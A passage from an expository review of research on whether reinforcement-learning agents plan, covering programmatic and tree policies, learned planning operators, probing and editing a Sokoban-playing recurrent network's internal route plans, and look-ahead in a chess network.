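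A tree that a solver can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER's deep trees for this, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that these trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. The method in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils a network into a tree and then prunes the tree in stages. A person can compare one stage with the next to see which branches were removed and how that affected the decisions and the benchmark score.

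Programs can be far more compact than trees if the programmer provides more of the structure. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive in the racing simulator TORCS and then searched for a short program that imitates it. They supplied a small programming language and a template, called a sketch, in which the program may branch on sensor readings and each branch contains a PID controller. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that corrects an error according to its current size, accumulated total and rate of change. The search has to find the branching conditions and the constants.

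The program it found for the accelerator uses only two of the 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, the program aims for an engine-speed reading of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. Its steering and acceleration programs can complete a lap. They perform worse than the network, but they drive more smoothly, tolerate more noise and transfer better to unfamiliar tracks. Verma and colleagues give much of the credit to the sketch, which rules out erratic driving from the start. So some of what looks like knowledge extracted from the network is control-engineering knowledge that they built into the sketch. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) returns to TORCS and two other test problems and argues that such tests are unfair to programs.

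### New actions in an existing vocabulary

Trees and programs of this kind choose one action at a time. A planner needs operators, like those for "unlock" and "enter", which describe an action's preconditions and effects. *SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2021) starts with a planner that has most of its operators but lacks one it needs.

In their example, an agent has to open a locked door with a ball in front of it. The programmers have given it operators for going to objects, picking them up and using the key, with a hand-written routine for each. They have also given it a detector that reports which facts are true, such as whether the door is blocked. None of the operators safely moves the ball out of the way, so the planner finds no plan. The agent then explores with low-level moves until it happens to shift the ball and the planner finds a plan when called again: go to the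 key, pick it up, go to the door, and use the key.

SPOTTER works backwards through this plan to find the facts that must hold before its first step. These facts become the effects of the new operator, and a Q-learner learns to bring them about. To find the operator's preconditions, SPOTTER searches for combinations of facts under which the learner's average value is above 0.9. The planner can then use the new operator like any other.

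The agent solved the blocked-door puzzle within 20,000 episodes and immediately reused the operator in a third puzzle with a different goal. Three versions of ordinary Q-learning took 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes to converge. Two of them had the same hand-written routines as SPOTTER, so the routines alone do not explain the difference. Sarathy and colleagues acknowledge that pure reinforcement learning eventually overtakes SPOTTER on any single task, because a route divided into subgoals may not be the shortest. The learned routine would also fail if the door were one square higher.

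The averaging is also a weakness. If nine states have a value of 0.99 and a tenth has a value of 0.1, the average is 0.901, so SPOTTER accepts preconditions that include a state where the operator usually fails. A plan that uses the operator may look valid but fail. The operators can also be hard to read. In a longer run, a single learner produced 9,049 sets of preconditions for the same effects, although later, more general sets replaced nearly all of them.

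SORL, the system in *Creativity of AI* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2021), needs no initial operators. It turns each change in the facts into an operator. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, if the agent walks from the middle ladder to the right one while the key is still in place, SORL records an operator with "at the middle ladder" and "key exists" as preconditions and "at the right ladder" as an effect. The paper reports performance comparable to other methods with less training data. A person must still supply the list of possible facts and a function that reads them from the screen.

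### Symbols defined by skills

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) shows how an agent can work out for itself which facts it needs. The agent starts with a set of skills, such as "open the cupboard". Each skill is a small control program. One symbol names the set of states in which the skill can start, and another names the set in which it can end. "The cupboard is open" roughly means any state that the opening skill leads to.

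These sets are what the agent needs to check a plan. Suppose it is somewhere in a set of states Z and wants to use skill 1 and then skill 2. If I₁ and I₂ are the sets where the skills can start, and Im(Z, 1) is the set of states that skill 1 can lead to from Z, the plan is certain to be executable exactly when

Z ⊆ I₁ and Im(Z, 1) ⊆ I₂

For the plan "unlock, enter" to work, the robot must be able to unlock from wherever it starts, and to enter from every state that unlocking can lead to. If it can enter from only some of those states, the plan might fail. Konidaris and colleagues prove that an agent can check any sequence of its skills if it can represent the set of states where each skill can be used and the set of states the skill can lead to. They also prove that every correct test needs these sets. When outcomes are uncertain, they replace the sets with probability distributions, and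 the agent calculates a plan's chance of success.

The researchers tested the method on a game in which a character has to fetch treasure from behind locked doors. They programmed nine skills for the agent, which then carried out randomly chosen skills 4,000 times and recorded where each could start and what it changed. From these records it formed 30 symbols and 345 operators, and a standard planner then solved the whole game in 181 milliseconds. The shortest solution uses skills 42 times, which takes about 3,800 low-level actions. Many of the operators describe situations that cannot occur, such as climbing down a ladder from inside a concrete block, but these do no harm as long as the agent never gets into those situations.

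They also used a real robot with two arms, which had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The robot learned 12 operators from 167 uses of its skills and could then find plans in about 5 milliseconds. The robot cannot open a container while it holds the bottle, and a bright light in the cupboard blinds its camera. Its plan for filling the cupboard therefore opens the cooler, goes to the cupboard, turns off the light, opens the door and only then returns for the bottle. Nobody had programmed these dependencies as rules. The robot replans after each skill it executes.

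Konidaris and colleagues do not start from a neural policy, so their symbolic version has no original score to preserve. The robot completed both tasks, but its model contains errors. One operator gives a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard will flip the light switch, because of a fault in how the system compressed a camera image. They describe the experiment as a very limited demonstration, in surroundings they had simplified. They wrote the skills themselves and put printed tags on the objects so the skills could find them.

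The symbols come without meaningful names. The robot's planner uses "symbol4", for example, which the researchers could interpret as "cupboard closed" only after looking at averaged images of the matching states. Another program can check and use such a plan immediately, but a person first needs to know what each symbol means. The symbols may also leave out something a person would expect. The robot has no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard", because a bottle that is neither in the cooler nor in the gripper must be there.

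*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) starts from symbols rather than skills. Programmers provide symbols such as Grasped(robot, stick), and the robot uses demonstrations to learn skills that make them true. In *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), the robot learns both the symbols and the neural skills from raw demonstrations. Its symbols are relational, meaning that they can describe relations between objects, whereas those of Konidaris and colleagues each describe one fixed fact about one particular scene. With this method, programmers have less to define than with any of the earlier ones, but the robot needs demonstrations of the task, while Clarion and SPOTTER learn by trial and error.

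## Do deep reinforcement learners form plans inside the network?

Plan extraction cannot show whether the network itself formed a plan, so researchers look for plans in its activations. Much of this work studies one kind of network, the DRC agent, on one puzzle, Sokoban.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The usual research version has an 8 × 8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it. It cannot pull a box or push one that has a wall or another box on the far side, so many moves are irreversible. To push a box out of a corner, the agent would have to stand where the wall is, so the box stays there for the rest of the game. If that corner is not a target, the agent can no longer solve the level.

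The rewards can lead a short-sighted agent into such mistakes. Bush and colleagues give their agent 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. Suppose one target is at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing a nearby box onto the first target earns 1 immediately but blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. With a discount factor of 0.97, a finishing bonus 40 steps away is worth 10 × 0.97⁴⁰, or about 3. The agent therefore earns more by forgoing the immediate reward, but it has to look ahead to discover this.

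Memorising levels doesn't help, because researchers test the agents on levels they have never seen. DeepMind has published a collection of levels in three grades of difficulty. The easiest has 900,000 training levels. The medium grade contains levels that a small DRC agent failed ten times in a row, and the hard grade contains levels that a larger, better-trained DRC agent failed to solve.

### The DRC agent and its behaviour

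Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the DRC agent to test whether a network could learn to plan without components designed for planning. The agent's memory is a stack of grids, one for each layer, with a position for every square of the board. In each round of computation, every layer updates each position using its old contents, the contents of the neighbouring positions, a summary of the whole grid and the current view of the board. The most studied version has three layers and runs three rounds before each move, and its memory carries over from one move to the next. The network then outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. Training adjusts both by trial and error.

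Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute before acting. After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99% of the easiest unseen levels. An agent with built-in forward simulation solved 84%, and a network whose structure mirrors a planning algorithm solved 56%. When they trained the DRC agent on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. An agent trained on levels with four boxes also did well on levels with seven.

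To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level. This raised its success rate on medium levels by about 5%. The DRC agent's memory changes while the board stays the same, so the delay gives it more computation on the same problem. The corridor agent could not benefit from a delay, because it would compare the same numbers in its Q-table every time.

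This behaviour suggests planning but doesn't require it. An ordinary image-recognition network with no memory between moves solved 96% of the easy levels, so a high score is little evidence of how an agent solves them. Standing still might help only because the extra updates give the network time to take in the whole board before it applies some rule of thumb, since each update mainly passes information between neighbouring squares.

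### Reading future moves from the activations

Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC agent with three layers and three rounds per move. They trained it for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels of the easiest grade. They guessed that such an agent would plan square by square, and they chose two properties to look for:

- **Agent direction:** the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
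- **Box direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each property has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose four squares lie in a row, with the agent on the first, a box on the second and a target on the fourth. The agent is about to push the box right twice. The box direction is then "right" for the second and third squares and "never" for the first and fourth. The agent will enter the second and third squares from the left and will not enter the fourth. The values always refer to the future, so the box direction of the second square changes to "never" after the first push. The researchers therefore had to let each game finish before labelling its earlier positions.

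They then trained probes to predict these labels from the network's memory. The smallest probe sees the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. For each of the five values k, it multiplies these numbers g by 32 learned weights and adds up the results:

lₖ = wₖ · g

The probe outputs the value with the highest total. It has 5 × 32 = 160 parameters and uses the same ones for every square of the board. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

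The agent never enters most squares again, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. To prevent this from inflating the results, Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1. For each label, the F1 score combines how often the probe is correct when it gives that label with the share of the label's true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the five labels, so always answering "never" would score less than 0.2, while a perfect probe would score 1.

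As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, without the network. The table averages the F1 scores they report for the five labels. The ranges cover the network's three layers.

| What the probe sees | Agent direction | Box direction |
|---|---|---|
| Network's memory for one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network's memory for a 3 × 3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
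| Board, 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The gap is large, but the baseline is weak because its input is only one square or a small patch, which often doesn't show where the boxes and targets are. Any network that had gathered information about the rest of the board would have an advantage over it, even without a plan.

The small size of the probe is better evidence. Sokoban is deterministic and the trained agent always takes its top-rated move, so the starting position determines everything the agent will do. A sufficiently powerful probe could predict the future from the board alone by simulating the agent and the game. A weighted sum of 32 numbers cannot run that simulation, so if it recovers the direction in which a box will leave a square many moves later, the network must have done most of the computation.

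In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on the hard levels. Their box probe could predict moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

### Changing the plan

The network might still compute where the boxes will go only as a by-product of estimating future reward, and choose its moves in some other way. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the agent's memory and watched what it did.

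A trained probe provides the means for such an edit. Its weights wₖ point in the direction in which the numbers change when a square's value is k, so adding wₖ to the memory for a square should make the network treat the square as having that value:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

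| Edited layer | Walking: trained probe | Walking: random weights | Pushing: trained probe | Pushing: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained weights worked far better, but random weights succeeded surprisingly often. The random weights' results varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points for walking. They probably succeeded so often because the levels have only two routes, so any disturbance that turns the agent away from the short one is likely to send it down the long one. The same effect may explain part of the trained weights' success.

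Another experiment partly avoids this problem, because the edit has to improve the agent's play. The researchers built 200 levels around the blocked corridor described above. The agent normally pushes the box onto the entrance target at once and fails every level, but it solves most of them if it first stands still for a few moves. In one version, the researchers edited only the entrance square, so that its value indicated that the agent would later walk through it into the corridor, and left the memory for the box unchanged. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way and solved the level.

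This result is hard to explain without a plan, because an edit concerning a later step changed an earlier one. The corridor agent could not show this effect, since its choice in A depends only on the values stored for A.

The same experiment also shows that a probe can read a property from a layer where that property doesn't affect the agent's behavior. Box direction is easiest to read in the second layer, where the small probe scores 0.93. But when the researchers edited only the box direction in that layer, the agent did no better than with random weights. The edit did work in the third layer.

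Taufeeque and colleagues found a wider gap between how accurately probes read the network's memory and how often edits based on those probes worked. They edited the memory at about 24,000 moments in ordinary hard levels, adjusting the size of each edit to the network's current activations. Their agent-direction probe had an F1 score of 72%, but only 7% of the edits based on it changed the agent's move as intended. For box direction, the F1 score was 86% and the success rate was 49%. That success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any alternative direction worked, excluding pushes that would obviously trap the box.

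Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, suggest why the 7% is so much lower than the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved for walking. Agent direction influences the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the tests on ordinary levels included moments when it was. In the levels with a short and a long path, the agent is only walking. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the network ignores a property or that the researchers edited the property when it did not affect the next move.

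Together, the edits are good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but weaker evidence that it evaluates the plans, which is the remaining condition in Bush and colleagues' test for planning.

### When the plans appear in training

If the agent's plans explain why it benefits from extra computation, the plans and the benefit should develop together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and measured how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when it had to stand still for five moves first. Copies with better-formed plans gained more from the delay, and the correlation was strong.

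This correlation alone proves little, because almost everything about an agent improves early in training. The probe scores would also start low whatever the network contained, because an agent at the start of training moves almost at random, and no probe could predict such moves well. A stricter control would give an untrained network the positions from the trained agent's games and probe it for the trained agent's moves.

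Standing still for five moves gives the network 15 extra rounds of computation. In the fully trained agent, the plan that the probes decode matches the agent's later moves more closely as these rounds go by. In the early copies, this improvement appears at about the same stage of training as the ability to solve more levels with extra time. This is more likely if the agent used the time to improve its plan than if the time only helped it take in the board.

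The agent also sometimes gets this time on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When a circle began, the decoded box plan had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar points in other games, and it then improved faster than usual. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six moves at the start of a level, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

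### Whose vocabulary is it?

The agent's plans appear in human terms because the researchers chose the two properties before training the probes. The symbols in extracted rules had the same problem. A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for, and a successful probe may detect something merely correlated with the property it was trained on. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) avoids trained probes because they can confound the evidence for planning.

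Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of timed moves, such as "left, left, up", which is the most natural way to write a plan down. They trained probes to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. Each probe took a whole layer as input and had 10,240 parameters, but did only modestly better than probes that took the whole board as input. Probing can therefore count against a proposed way of describing a plan, since the network does not seem to store its plan as timed moves, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

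Probing is less good at distinguishing between similar properties. When the researchers replaced the direction from which the agent enters a square with the direction in which it leaves, the small probes did moderately worse. Replacing the direction in which a box leaves a square with the direction in which it arrives made even less difference. High probe scores therefore show that the network represents something close to these properties, but not exactly what it represents.

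In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues examined their DRC agent more directly, without trained probes, so a probe cannot have created the patterns they found. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 20 that each correspond to a box moving in one particular direction, 10 that do the same for the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. If a box channel for "right" is strongly active at some square, a box on that square will later move right.

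These channels also matter to the agent's play. When the researchers repeatedly erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier rounds, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. The main results held for four other networks they had trained separately. However, people chose the labels and could not interpret 21 of the channels.

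Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms plans, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. On average, the teams rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They generally probed for properties similar to those Bush and colleagues had used, but had more trouble using them to change the agent's behaviour. Chung also co-authored the earlier paper, which may have been in the language models' training data. But other research systems built on the same models recovered no more than about a fifth of the findings, partly because they chose unsuitable properties to probe, so recall alone seems unlikely to explain the teams' success.

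The vocabulary may still depend heavily on the puzzle and the network. Sokoban takes place on a grid, and the DRC agent's memory has the same layout, so it can easily store one arrow per square. Bush and colleagues got similar results with DRC agents of other sizes and with a network that has no memory between moves, and similar preliminary results in a simplified Pac-Man. All of these networks have grid-shaped layers and play on grids. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports what it calls, with appropriate caution, "planning-like" behaviour in a less tidy setting, where agents with recurrent networks search for food, avoid predators and see only part of their surroundings.

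### An implicit plan made readable

The trained DRC agent outputs one move at a time and never states where the boxes will go. Its plan is implicit, existing only in its activations. The probes use those activations to produce an explicit map of arrows. A person or a program can check these discrete symbols against the rules of Sokoban, for example by looking for an arrow that pushes a box into a wall.

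Making this map is a form of plan extraction, but it provides different evidence from Sun and Sessions's method. Their search program puts the actions in order itself, whereas the small probe labels each square separately, without access to the labels it gives neighbouring squares. The arrows still usually join up into continuous routes from boxes to targets, so the routes must come from the network rather than the probe.

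The DRC agent's map is more than a policy because it labels some squares "never". A policy, like the best moves in the corridor agent's table, gives an action for any state the agent might reach, whereas the map marks which squares the agent and the boxes will use in this game. The network also works out a new map for every level, while the corridor agent's table stays the same after training.

The map is nevertheless an incomplete plan. It shows where each box will go but not which box the agent will move first, so it isn't the full sequence of actions that Bush and colleagues mean by a plan. It also holds only one arrow of each kind per square, so if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, it shows only the first crossing. The network represents both crossings. Taufeeque and colleagues found separate channels for moves in the near and the more distant future, and the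 second crossing appears in the long-term channels well before the first has happened.

Some arrows are also missing or wrong, particularly those for the agent's walks between pushes, although the network nearly always corrects these mistakes as the game goes on. A second program given the map at the start of a game would therefore have to work out the order of the boxes and some of the walking itself.

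## How does such a network compute its plan?

The arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded from the DRC agent change from one round of computation to the next, so they could watch a plan form. It usually begins as several short, separate pieces. Some start at a box and grow in the direction the box would travel, while others start at a target and grow backwards towards a box. Pieces for different boxes grow at the same time, and a route is complete when a piece from a box meets one from a target. Computer scientists call this strategy bidirectional search. It can be much faster than searching from one end, because each search covers only part of the distance.

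The agent also abandons routes that turn out to be blocked, and in one level it changed which target it would push a box to. The probes could follow these changes but couldn't show what makes the arrows spread. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's weights, the fixed numbers that training produces.

### How a path grows

The network stores its routes in the path channels, where a high value marks a square that a box or the agent will leave in a particular direction. At each update, the network changes these values using convolution kernels, which are small tables of weights. A kernel determines how a square's new value depends on the old values of that square and its neighbours, and the network applies the same kernel at every square.

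A simplified formula shows what the kernels do. Let R(r, c) be the value of the box-right channel in row r and column c, counting rows from the top, and let D(r, c) be the value of the box-down channel. Leaving out the network's gates and the other two directions, the new value is

R′(r, c) = squash[ k R(r, c) + f R(r, c−1) + b R(r, c+1) + t D(r−1, c) − w D(r, c) + e(r, c) ]

where "squash" keeps the result within fixed limits. The terms have different jobs:

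- k preserves what the square already holds.
- f extends a path forwards. A box pushed right from the square on the left will arrive here and may continue.
- b extends a path backwards. If a box has to leave the square on the right, it could get there from here.
- t turns a corner. A box pushed down from the square above will arrive here and may then go right.
- w makes rival directions on the same square suppress each other.
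- e is the signal from the board, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls.

The kernels' weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as part of a learned transition model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. Nobody built this knowledge into the network, and it was never trained to predict the next board.

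### One short route

Suppose a box stands in row 1, column 1 of an open area, and the target is in row 3, column 3. The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The network works out its route as follows:

1. The board signal activates both "down" and "right" on the box's square. It also activates "right" on the square to the left of the target and "down" on the square above the target.
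2. The forward weights carry "down" from the box's square to the one below, in row 2. The backward weights carry "right" from row 3, column 2 to row 3, column 1. The turning weights join these two pieces, because a box pushed down from row 2 arrives in row 3. The other route grows in the same way.
3. The forward weights would also carry "right" onto the target and beyond it. A negative signal at the target cancels this.
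4. "Down" and "right" are now both active on the box's square, and each suppresses the other. A slight advantage for one of them grows until the other disappears.
5. If "down" wins, the agent has to push from above. The network therefore copies "down" into an agent channel, one square higher than the box. Further channels pick out the move for the square where the agent is standing and pass it to the output.

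In a level with two equally good routes like these, Taufeeque and colleagues saw both routes in the network's activity during the first step. By the end of the second step, the network had settled on "down" for the box's square, because its "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than its "right" channels do, whatever the level.

### Testing the mechanism

The suppression between rival directions has the most direct support. When Taufeeque and colleagues deleted the kernels that connect the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active and the network no longer settled on one. These connections appeared early in training, between 10 and 19 million steps into a run of 2 billion.

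To see how the network backs out of a dead end, the researchers used a larger level in which a path growing backwards from the target soon runs into a wall. The wall produces a negative value, and the kernels that extend paths spread this value back along the failed path. As the path weakens, another branch replaces it and connects to the box. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was collapsing next to a negative square. The edit prevented the collapse in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but only 49% in the channels for imminent ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in those channels, such as suppressing rival directions.

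The evidence for path extension is less specific. The agent trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares, walls included, and on much larger boards its paths fade after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain the network's memory by 1.2. They also had to replace the network's output stage, which works for only one board size. The paths then reached further, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level that it had failed before. One would expect this if the kernels extend paths, but the change strengthened all the kernels in this group, including those with other functions. Larger factors made the plan chaotic.

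Editing the path channels directly also changes the agent's behaviour. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% the same group had achieved with a trained probe. Editing the channels that hold only the next move worked about 99% of the time, but this is weak evidence about planning because those channels are so close to the output.

### Does the network compare its routes?

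The earlier experiments left the most doubt about evaluation, the second condition for planning. The pruning experiments show that the network checks whether a route is feasible, since a wall at one end of a path can remove the whole path. To test whether it also estimates how good a feasible route is, the researchers used a level where a box could reach the target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They started the network with both routes drawn except for the last two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

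The agent's usual preference for short routes therefore seems to arise because they connect first and then suppress the others. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a planner that compared predicted rewards would favour the shorter route however much of it was already drawn. Like a Q-value, the strength of a path spreads from the target and decides between actions, but it does not include the step penalties. The network thus meets the second condition only in a limited sense. It can detect that a route is impossible, but when two routes are possible it picks the one with the stronger activity.

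### What the agent does with extra time

The network extends its planned paths a few squares at a time, so a path to a distant target takes several steps to complete. If the agent moves before then, it may push a box somewhere that makes the level unsolvable. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues examined levels that the agent fails when it starts at once but solves after standing still for six steps. Without the delay, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Extra time helped more on levels with long solutions, but the success rate fell slightly when the delay exceeded 16 steps.

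The agent gives itself some of this time by walking in circles. The researchers collected 13,702 circles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. During a circle, the decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar points in other games. The two distributions overlap, so some circles may be accidental.

Two further experiments support the idea that the agent circles to gain time. The original agent cannot stay in place, so the researchers trained new agents that could do so at a reduced penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more these agents waited, while the total number of steps they spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. In the other experiment, the researchers stopped the original agent just before it began a circle and made it stand still for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the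 same moves as it had without the intervention for 30 steps or more. This suggests that the agent circles for the extra rounds of computation rather than to reach a better position.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that Sokoban agents with a memory work best with only two to four layers, while agents without one benefit from more. A shallow network with a memory seems to do less planning at each step and do the rest over the next few steps.

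### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network proposes moves and evaluates positions, and the search explores the continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the network alone. It computes a probability for every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. Even without the search, its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600. Unlike the DRC agent, it was trained on games in which a tree search had chosen the moves, so it could learn by imitating the results of planning.

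The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker network does not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about h4 before it moves the knight.

To locate such information, they made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They ran the network on both versions. Then they ran it again on the original, but replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If this makes the correct move much less likely, the replaced activations held information the network was using to choose it.

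Replacing the tenth layer's activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had altered.

The researchers also found one route by which this information reaches the first move. The network is a transformer, in which components called attention heads copy information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads copy information along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers blocked the heads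 for the relevant piece from copying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. This suggests that the network works out what the piece could do from that square.

A probe given the first move's landing square predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. These results cover only difficult puzzles that have one best line and that the network solves, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games.

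### Further ahead, and other lines of play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles and found that the fifth move also affects the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh move, the player's own fourth, has a weak effect and seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The results depend heavily on which squares the moves share and whether the line ends in checkmate, and different attention heads matter in different cases. Cruz could not determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

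Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play at a time. Cruz selected 609 positions in which the network gives roughly equal probability to two first moves, each beginning a different line. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. A comparison of the two lines would produce this effect, but the effect does not show how the network assigns a value to each line.

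Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer Leela network's computation into simpler features and traced which of these affect each candidate move. Separate groups of features largely support different moves in parallel. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced the mistake to features that give too much weight to the defensive role of another pawn, an explanation based on this position alone.

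Such failures are common in puzzles. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the older network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gives the right move but the final output is wrong. The look-ahead still works in these puzzles. A probe can read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues found still makes the right move less likely. But the last layers shift towards safe moves, and most of the solutions involve a sacrifice. When the researchers changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

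A plan can therefore influence a network's output and still not determine it, so the third condition for planning is a matter of degree.

### How this differs from tree search

A textbook tree search builds a tree of the positions that could follow from the current one. A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, expands the position with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated cost to the goal. Monte Carlo tree search, which Leela's full engine uses, visits promising moves more often and plays the one with the most visits. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the DRC agent with such programs on the parts that any search needs, and the table extends their comparison to Leela's network.

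| Part of a search | Tree search | DRC agent | Leela's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explores | Complete future positions | Pieces of route on one map | Future moves, stored on their landing squares |
| Where moves lead | Rules or a separate model | Kernels that shift activity by one square | Probably attention heads that follow piece movements |
| What it explores first | The most promising positions | All pieces at once | Unknown, though it can consider several lines |
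| How it chooses | Lowest cost or most visits | Stronger paths suppress weaker ones | Unknown, with a late shift towards safe moves |

The DRC agent's map stays the same size however long the route is, so its method avoids the exponential growth of a search tree. The method is more like water spreading through a maze, where the water that takes a short path reaches the far end first.

Each position in a search tree records where every box would be after the preceding moves, so the program can detect that moving one box opens or closes a route for another. Nobody has found a comparable series of future boards in the DRC agent. Yet it solves levels in which the boxes interact, and it sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to a second and then returns to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how it decides when to switch, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly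 changing an obstacle sometimes leads it to choose a worse plan. In 2024, the same group found no relation between how much thinking time a level requires and how many positions A* expands to solve it.

Researchers understand the chess network less well than the Sokoban network. They know where some information about later moves is located and how part of it travels through the network, but they do not have a step-by-step account of the computation. The role of the opponent's reply is especially unclear. Probes can read the reply from the activations, and a tree search would need it to evaluate the third move, yet disrupting it has little direct effect on the network's choice.

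Leela's full engine runs a tree search on top of the same network, so the two can be compared directly. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the puzzles that the network gets wrong, its most visited move was correct in 99.4% of them. The engine needed fewer visits when it took its move suggestions from the network's second-to-last layer instead of the last.

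## How does prompting make a language model plan?

Prompting methods change a language model's prompt, the text it receives as input, without changing its weights. The simplest method adds a sentence asking for a plan. In more elaborate methods, a program calls the model many times, decides what goes into each prompt and keeps track of the replies. Leela's full engine similarly gets better moves out of its network by calling it many times from a search program.

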